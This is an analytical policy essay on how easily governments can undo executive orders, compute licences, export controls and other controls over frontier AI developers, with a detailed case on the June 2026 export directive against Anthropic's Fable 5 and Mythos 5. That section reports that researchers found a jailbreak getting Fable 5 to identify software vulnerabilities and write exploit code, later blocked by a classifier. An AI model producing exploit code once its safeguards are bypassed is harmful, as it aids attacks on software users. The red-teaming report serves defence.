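# How reversible are the different instruments of state control over AI developers?

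## What it means to reverse state control of an AI developer

State control of an AI developer means that a government directs, restrains or owns part of a company that trains advanced AI models. The companies most affected are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and governments have begun to treat their models as a matter of national security. After a government takes control in an emergency, it or its successor may want to give up that control, or a court may order it to. How easy it is to reverse control depends a good deal on the legal instrument the government originally chose.

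### The instruments

The list below runs roughly from regulation to ownership.

- An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Presidents can use one to make developers report large training runs (the computation that produces a model), relying on laws such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets them prioritise contracts, direct industrial resources and require information from firms.
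- A compute licence is government permission to train or run AI above a set amount of computation, or to hold the chips for it.
- An export control forbids sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or persons without a licence.
- A defense contract sets the terms on which the military uses a model. A supply-chain-risk designation works the other way and bars a supplier from specified government contracts and from contractors' work on them.
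- Classification turns research into a state secret, open only to people with a security clearance.
- A golden share gives the government vetoes over named company decisions, whatever the share is worth. A board seat gives its nominee a vote on the company's affairs generally.
- A shareholding makes the government a part-owner. It may begin as a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price until a fixed date.
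- In an outright takeover the government runs the company itself, as Washington did with the railroads in 1917.

The order is only approximate, because classifying a laboratory's main line of research would interfere with its work far more than state ownership of a small block of shares would.

### Control that grows lever by lever

Writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalization" for state control that accumulates through instruments like these, without a single moment of takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, describes the likely sequence in the United States. The government first gains visibility through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then acquires a say over certain training runs and deployments, and over the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained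 model. Later, the company takes on classified projects and comes to depend on defense procurement, and the government directs some of its capacity. Takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fall short or a crisis occurs. It would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, and a private company that works under clearances, reporting duties and government priority already gives the state most of what it wants.

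In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence and export controls as nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. This seems too broad a use of the word. Banks and drug makers have heavy reporting duties, but few people would call them nationalized.

The idea is still useful here because a government that gained control in pieces has to give it up the same way. A government that has seized a company can, at least in principle, hand it back in one transaction. If it instead controls the company through a reporting order, an export rule, a contract clause and some shares, it has to end each by a separate procedure, probably with different officials in charge.

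Some parts of state control may have no legal form. The Cairo Review cites reporting that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and continuous consultation around major launches, although the executive order of June 2026 made such access voluntary. This is second-hand evidence about what executives believe. If they are right, there is no legal text to repeal, and the practice will end only when officials stop expecting it and companies notice.

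### Removal and restoration

"Reversing" an instrument can mean removal, which ends its legal force, or restoration, which returns the company, its market and its staff to roughly where they would have been without it.

Suppose a government requires every AI developer to report how much computation each large training run used, where it took place, and what it was for. Two years later, a new government repeals the requirement in a day, but the repeal doesn't undo the effects the requirement has already had. The government still has two years of reports. Its officials know how each company plans its research, and some of them may since have gone to work for a competitor. While the requirement was in force, one developer kept its runs just below the reporting threshold and built a weaker model than it otherwise would have.

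Restoration is also harder to verify than repeal. Anyone can look up the date of a repeal, but verifying restoration means comparing the company with where it would have been without the instrument, which nobody can observe. In a slow industry, the company's position before the instrument might serve as a substitute, but AI moves too fast for that. A developer that after a year regains exactly the staff, chips and models it had at the start is a year behind its rivals. Any claim that a company has been restored is therefore an estimate, and people with different interests will estimate differently.

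Not everyone will want a developer fully restored to how it was before state control. If a security rule led a developer to protect its model weights better, few people would want the developer to return to weaker protection after the rule ended.

### Five questions to ask of any instrument

Five questions cover most of what matters in reversing an instrument of state control: who can end it and by what act, how long that takes, what must be spent or given up, who gains from keeping it, and what remains changed afterwards.

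The number of people who must agree to reverse a form of state control depends on who has the power to reverse it. A president can revoke an executive order alone. Repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. An override needs 290 and 67 votes. Wiblin is explaining why a strong AI law will be hard to pass, but the same thresholds would also make it hard to repeal.

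Time matters more in AI than in most industries, because a few months can separate one model from its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to build more advanced AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he proposes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. If a pause of that length is enough to slow the frontier, a year is a long time to wait for a control to be removed. Litigation can easily take that long. Anthropic went to court in March 2026 over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the company was still contesting one of the rulings in mid-November.

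Ending an instrument of control burdens others besides the government and the developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that, while that dispute runs, federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption to their work. Some will presumably pay to switch to another supplier, and they may see no reason to pay again to switch back. Ending a shareholding means finding a buyer at a price the treasury can defend. A government may have full legal power to give up control but be unwilling to bear the expense.

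Those who gain from an instrument of state control will fight to keep it, and they may include the regulated company. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that start-ups cannot. Sacks is arguing against regulation and has every reason to put the point strongly, but the mechanism is familiar, since a firm that has already paid to comply loses an advantage when the rule is repealed. Kalash sees something similar in public shareholdings. A stake of a few per cent could serve an AI company as political insurance against punitive regulation or antitrust action, and a state that owns shares may become less willing to investigate. Neither side would then have much reason to end the arrangement.

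The gap between removal and restoration consists of the effects that remain after a control is lifted, including what officials have learned, the loss of staff and customers, and changed expectations. The Cairo Review argues that President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to share safety-test results, made it normal to treat frontier models as subject to exceptional state scrutiny. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, yet his own June 2026 order asks developers for access to models before release. This request could be a lasting effect of Biden's order, but it could equally be a response to the much more dangerous models of 2026, and the sequence of events alone does not show which.

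### Severity and reversibility

The harshest instruments of state control are often easier to undo than milder ones. An order that stops a developer from offering its best model is among the most severe forms of regulation, but the official who issued it can lift it within days. The restriction that the US government placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 proved temporary. A 5 per cent government stake without votes barely affects the company's daily work, but it may last for decades because nothing forces the government to sell, the stake may pay a return, and officials can leave the decision to their successors. Even a warrant, which expires on a set date, can last for years. The Defense Department's warrant in MP Materials, a producer of rare earth magnets, runs for ten years, which is longer than two presidential terms.

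A harsh instrument may even be more likely to end than a mild one, because the company, its customers and its investors have more reason to fight it.

Policy writing on AI tends to order these instruments by how intrusive they are, and no published study appears to rank them by how easily a government can undo them. Without such a ranking, an official who picks the least intrusive instrument to keep options open may be picking the one that stays in place longest.

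### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that governments do not fully give up the powers they take on. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. According to a summary of the book by the economics website Econlib, Washington raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on regulatory powers in each crisis. It gave up much of the added power when the crisis ended, but never all of it, so it began each crisis with more power than it had at the start of the last. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. According to the Independent Institute, a research organisation sympathetic to his view, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 on conventional measures.

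State controls outlast the crises that prompted them mainly for three reasons. First, crises create new agencies and legal authorities, which do not dissolve by themselves. Econlib's *Government Growth* describes how wartime powers became part of statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings that peacetime officials could draw on. Second, controls create beneficiaries. The same entry traces New York City's rent controls to the Second World War, and sitting tenants had an obvious interest in keeping them. Third, people's beliefs change. Citizens who have lived under emergency controls come to find them ordinary, and officials have a precedent to cite the next time.

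The main objection is that governments did dismantle many of these controls. The US government returned the railroads to their owners in 1920. *Government Growth* accepts the ratchet but grants that much of the wartime expansion was reversed. Nuclear weapons, an extreme case of state control over a technology, offer partial support for the objection. The American arsenal was drawn down from the mid-1960s, and Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall have to account for this when they extend Higgs's model to the arsenal in a symposium described by the Independent Institute.

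The objection and the thesis are compatible. Suppose a government adopts ten controls during a war and repeals eight of them afterwards. Higgs would correctly point to the two that survive, and his critics would correctly point to the eight that were repealed. The thesis predicts that some controls will remain, but it is much less informative about how many or which kinds, and that is mostly what matters to a company subject to one particular instrument.

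The economist Tyler Cowen makes a different criticism in a passage that Econlib (2014) reproduced. He thinks most of the growth of government would probably have happened without war. As evidence, he points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. If he is right, some of the growth that looks like a lasting effect of crises was part of a trend already under way. This weakens Higgs's history of big government more than it weakens the narrower claim that emergency powers have lasting effects.

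The ratchet is only a reasonable default expectation for AI. Higgs studied a whole government over most of a century, and what happens to a single licence or shareholding may be quite different. The Cairo Review does argue for a ratchet in AI specifically, with each dispute over a dangerous model building pressure for new legal powers, but it bases this on a handful of episodes from a few months.

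### American control in December 2026

The United States has not nationalised any frontier developer, and Congress has not passed a law to govern them. An article reprinted in Ya Libnan at the start of December found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. The government's existing control rests on executive action under older statutes, on contracts and on promises.

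Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Days later, the president put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company could leave such an accord without anyone repealing anything, though the auditors and committees might well outlast the accord.

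Other instruments have more force. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*), a month after a California judge ruled for the company in a related case. The government has also repeatedly taken stakes in companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the policy. The holdings include about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed offering the government a 5 per cent stake.

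Legislation may come next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Common Dreams (2026), in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, reported that his plan would let the government block models it judged unsafe. It also reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

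## Executive orders, reporting duties and compute licences

An executive order is the quickest of these instruments to create and usually the quickest to end. Once the president signs it, the government publishes it in the Federal Register, its official daily journal. The order must rest on power that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president, but the president does not have to consult the public or Congress first. The same president or a later one can revoke the order by signing another, and the old one lapses that day. Congress can also override an order by statute, and a court can strike one down for lack of legal authority, but both take much longer.

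Agencies carry out most executive orders by writing the rules, opening the offices and collecting the information that the president asked for. Revoking an order cancels the instruction, but anything the agencies have already done under it generally stays in place until they undo it.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report any training run above 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), developers above the threshold had to notify the government of planned runs, explain how they would limit the hazards,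 and disclose the results of any tests of their models for biological risks, cyber risks and the ability to self-replicate. She notes that companies never had to perform any specific evaluation. The reporting duty gave the government no power to stop a run.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Developers and owners of large computing clusters would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models*.

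President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to identify agency actions taken under Order 14110 that conflicted with his policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The reporting regulation seems never to have got past the proposal stage. AGORA's policy archive entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as not finalised, though the entry is based on a copy made that November. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding.

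Removing the order took a day, but a good deal survived. Commerce had already collected answers to a mandatory survey from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, and a later order cannot undo what officials learned from the answers. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up to test models, lost its director in February 2025, but Commerce kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Developers also went on publishing safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or halt work. The order had never required these frameworks, so its end gave companies no legal reason to drop them.

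The threshold survived too, in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state. A president cannot revoke a state law by order, so in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which is slower and may fail. A developer that disbanded its reporting team in January 2025 would have needed one again by January 2026, when the California law took effect.

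### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for eighteen months after the government announced its rescission. The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. It required licences worldwide for exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most advanced models, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, announced the rescission and promised to formalise it later with a regulation. News organisations reported the rule as gone, and ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* is typical.

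Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce the rule. The clearest account is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In the web version of the announcement, Commerce was "announcing" a rescission, while in the downloadable version it was "initiating" one. Commerce later told GAO that the downloadable version was right, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rulemaking.

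Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent Congress its announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both chambers before it takes effect, and Congress then has a limited time to reject it through a fast procedure. Commerce argued that it was only deciding how to use its enforcement staff. GAO disagreed on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement. It compared the case with a student-loan policy under which the Education Department had suspended penalties for a year while borrowers still owed the money. GAO found that Commerce had gone further by treating everyone's duties as if they no longer existed, so its non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that it had to submit. The finding did not bring enforcement back. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access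 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes Commerce in November as saying that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The ambiguity created legal risk for exporters. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), one speaker asked how a company could defend itself by pointing to a website when the published regulation still required compliance. Companies can usually be penalised for export violations for five years afterwards, which is longer than a presidential term. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said officials had told some companies that they could still use the rule's new exemptions from licensing. For at least some firms, then, the rule's permissions apparently remained in effect after its prohibitions had stopped applying.

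Commerce sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) recorded. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the worldwide licensing requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exemptions, and was part of a new rule with its own controls on chips and remote computing.

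Commerce seems to have delayed repealing the Diffusion Rule because officials could not agree on what should come next. Congress exempted most export-control rulemaking from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so Commerce could have repealed the rule in May 2025, with immediate effect and without a replacement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that agencies were split on whether to issue the new rule at all. WilmerHale also expects more companies to reach the new rule's main threshold, since the Diffusion Rule had allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that computing power without a licence. Older controls on chips for China stayed in force throughout, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* noted at the start, so exporters never had a period without licensing.

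### The return of oversight in 2026

By mid-2026 the Trump administration was asking developers for some of what Biden's order had required. The next president can revoke the June order on voluntary model reviews in a day, and developers can decline a review while the order is in force. But a company that feels pressed into a voluntary review, as some executives reportedly do, has no decision to challenge in court, whereas a company refused a licence can sue if it thinks the refusal is unlawful.

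The White House accord of 29 September involves more changes to how the companies organise themselves. Besides hiring the auditors and setting up the review committees, they promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and teams to run those controls, the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that the auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended.

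Trump called the accord morally binding, conceding that it is not legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to enforce it. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long used that power over broken privacy promises, so it might treat a signatory's broken safety promise the same way. A company that openly left the accord would be harder to pursue and would mainly risk its reputation and its standing with the White House.

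Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The force must report to the president on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027, according to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. It will also recommend how agencies can respond better using their existing powers. Its charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats and for "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". At its first meeting, it asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take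 responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Trump created the Force without a statute, so he can dissolve it without one. But it has already prompted a second body, a task force that a Justice Department memo of 13 October set up to coordinate AI cases and deal with Clayton's group. Under the memo, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks them to, before they open investigations or bring charges in AI matters. The National Law Review expects this to slow cases down. A successor who abolished the Force would still have to find and withdraw the memo.

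The November elections mainly affect whether any of this becomes statute. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, about a month before the Force's report is due. They can hold hearings, subpoena documents and bargain over funding, but they cannot cancel a presidential order on their own. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats, with 56 seats, would need four Republicans and then Trump's signature. The Congressional Review Act lets a simple majority reject recent agency rules, probably including the November chip rule, but Trump could veto that too. If the two sides did agree on a law, only Congress could end it, whereas a president can end the current arrangements in a day.

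### How a compute licence works

A reporting duty lets a training run go ahead while the government learns about it. A compute licence requires permission before the run or the purchase of chips for it. The United States has no such licence for domestic training, but its export licensing uses the same steps, so the chip-export draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 serves as an example.

A licence applies above a threshold, which could be a number of operations used in training, as in Order 14110, or a number of chips. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any fixed threshold becomes less suitable over time. As ordinary developers buy more computing power, a threshold meant for a few very large companies comes to include small firms that may lack the means to comply. Thresholds for training computation also missed early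 "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from further training after the main run. Ball would regulate the company rather than the model.

The first of these problems directly affects reversibility, because a licence with a fixed threshold covers more companies each year without anyone deciding to extend it. Gains in algorithmic efficiency can have the opposite effect. Ball puts them at around 400 per cent a year, so a capability that needs 10^26 operations now might need a quarter of that or less next year and fall outside the licence. Either way, somebody has to keep revising the threshold, and each revision is a chance to loosen or tighten the control.

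Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the withdrawn draft would have placed a greater burden on applicants for larger orders. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have qualified for fast approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed preliminary clearance before applying, and would have had to disclose their business activities and how they used the equipment. For 200,000 processors or more under one organisation in one country, governments would have negotiated directly, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

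The draft would have required customers to let American officials inspect their sites after approval. An inspector checking compliance with a domestic training licence could roughly estimate the maximum size of a run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their rate of use and the length of the run. This would not show what the developer trained, so a serious inspection would also need the company's logs.

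Penalties for breaking the existing chip controls can include fines, prison for those responsible and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. For an AI developer, the most serious penalty would probably be the refusal of a licence for its next training run, because losing months at the frontier would hurt it more than a fine.

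### Repealing an order, a rule or a statute

How hard it is to end a compute licence depends heavily on the kind of law that created it. A president might try to create one by order under the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act could let the government take up so much computing power that private frontier training became practically impossible, though she adds that others contest whether this would work without Congress or the courts. A licence with such a weak legal basis would be easy to end, because the next president could revoke it or a judge might strike it down before then.

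An agency rule is harder to reverse. Outside exempt fields such as export control, an agency must normally repeal a rule through the same procedure used to make one, known as notice and comment. It publishes a proposal with its reasons, gives the public time to respond, often 60 days, considers the responses, and publishes a final version that answers the important objections. Opponents can then challenge the repeal in court.

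People who challenge a repeal in court may well win if the government's reasons are weak, as they did against the Reagan administration over car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit automatic restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that work without any action by the passenger. Its road-safety agency rescinded the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a rescission needs a reasoned explanation just as a new rule does. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to give one, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. In 1984 the department issued a new rule on automatic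 restraints.

The Court has since eased the duty somewhat. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) it held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with more detail where people have relied on the old policy. An agency that repealed a compute licence would therefore have to address its earlier findings about dangerous models. It would also have to explain why it preferred full repeal to a higher threshold. A year seems a reasonable guess for the rulemaking, and litigation could double that.

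Officials who don't want to wait can stop enforcing a licence requirement, as Commerce did with the Diffusion Rule. This gives companies immediate relief but doesn't repeal the requirement, so the next administration can resume enforcement with a memo.

Repealing a licence requirement set by statute takes an act of Congress. The need for legislation would also protect companies after a repeal, because a new president could not use the repealed law to bring the requirement back by executive order.

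### Whether licensed companies defend licensing

If large AI laboratories gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, as David Sacks alleges, they are also likely to defend a licensing requirement once it is in place. American airlines are a good test case. From 1938 an airline needed a federal certificate for each interstate route, and the Civil Aeronautics Board issued the certificates and controlled fares. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none.

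Most of the large airlines and their unions defended the system when Congress began to question it in 1975, but they lost within about three years. Southwest in Texas and Pacific Southwest in California each flew within a single state, where the board had no authority, and often charged around half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. Critics could therefore show passengers what regulation cost them. United, the largest airline, supported reform. The board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, was loosening its rules before Congress acted.

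The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 then removed the controls in stages. The board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later. It closed at the start of 1985, and a few of its functions passed to the Transportation Department. The act also guaranteed subsidised flights to small towns for ten years. Congress later made that programme permanent, and it continued for decades after the board closed.

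Sacks is therefore right about the incentive, but the airlines show that it need not make a licence permanent. The incentive also depends on what the licence does for its holders. Airline certificates kept competitors out, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have limited chipmakers' foreign sales without shielding them from foreign rivals. ABC News reported that Nvidia and AMD opposed the rule from the start. A licence to train frontier models would be more like an airline certificate, particularly if the government granted only a few. Critics of an AI licence might struggle to find an equivalent of Southwest, though, because a national licence would leave no comparable American developer outside it. They would have to point to foreign companies, and defenders could answer that those companies were taking risks the licence existed to prevent.

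### The five questions

The president can end an executive order alone, by signing another. This takes a day, although undoing what agencies did under the order can take months. It costs the government very little, and companies lose only what they spent on compliance. Few people gain enough from an order to fight hard for it. They are mainly the officials who receive information under it, and perhaps developers who can show customers that the government has examined their models. After an order ends, mostly knowledge and habits remain, along with any offices that a new administration finds useful and any provisions that states have copied into their own laws.

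The president, agency or Congress that created a compute licence can end it. A president could end a licence created by executive order in a day. An agency would probably need one to two years for a contested repeal, and repealing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months even without a duty to consult. Congress took about three years to pass airline deregulation and another six to finish it. When a licence ends, the government loses information about who holds the chips, and companies that planned around the licence have to revise their plans. Licence holders have good reason to keep a licence if it excludes competitors, but little reason if it only restricts their sales. The effect on the market would probably last longest, because new developers could enter after repeal but the licensed companies would already have spent years training models and signing customers.

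## Export controls on chips and models

An export control works much like a compute licence that applies only to foreign customers. The US government has restricted exports of AI chips for years, and in June 2026 it used an export control to stop Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners, which in practice made them unavailable to everyone. Officials imposed that control by letter and withdrew it eighteen days later, whereas a control that Congress imposed on commercial satellites lasted more than fifteen years.

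### How officials impose and lift a control

The US government keeps two main lists of export-controlled items. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other military items, and almost everything on it needs a licence. The Commerce Control List covers civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses, such as advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce list, and whether an exporter needs a licence under it depends on the item, destination, buyer and intended use.

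BIS can loosen a control by publishing a rule that takes the item off the list, by writing an exception for certain buyers, or by approving more licence applications. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence even for many ordinary American goods. A committee of several departments can add a company to that list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

The fastest way to impose an export control is for BIS to send a single company a letter saying it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

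Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an engineer on a work visa may need a licence to read a design that American colleagues can read without one. Permanent residents are exempt.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

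The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the government. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

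A nationality check at login would not have reliably blocked foreign employees' access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers had built such models into internal tools and automated agents, which could pass on a foreign employee's request without that person logging in to Anthropic. The law firm describes the directive as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

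Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers he relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the agency send letters to individual companies where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

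Lutnick stretched both powers. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Anthropic's customers sent requests to its servers and got answers back without receiving the weights, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the whole world.

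Anthropic also disputed the facts, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Kessler told the House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself, but Commerce does not seem to have published the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew something that Anthropic's tests missed.

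### How the order ended

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, which left it unclear what would satisfy the government. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria he would use to rescind the requirement and who would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's process for controlling an emerging technology, which involves other departments and public notice. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order.

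Lutnick loosened the control on 26 June. His letter, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

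On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In the statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The quick reversal therefore left the government's new reading of its powers untested. If the control had lasted a year, a judge might well have ruled on whether BIS can treat a conversation with a model as an export.

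### Whether the conditions outlived the order

According to the letter of 30 June summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

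Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and said its technical staff would work alongside the evaluators. It also promised the government significant computing power for testing and research, and early access to its threat reports.

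These conditions were clearly meant to outlast the order, since they cover models that did not yet exist. They also affected Mythos 5 immediately. On the day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its security partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them the model, but it was evidently not ready to act without the government's agreement.

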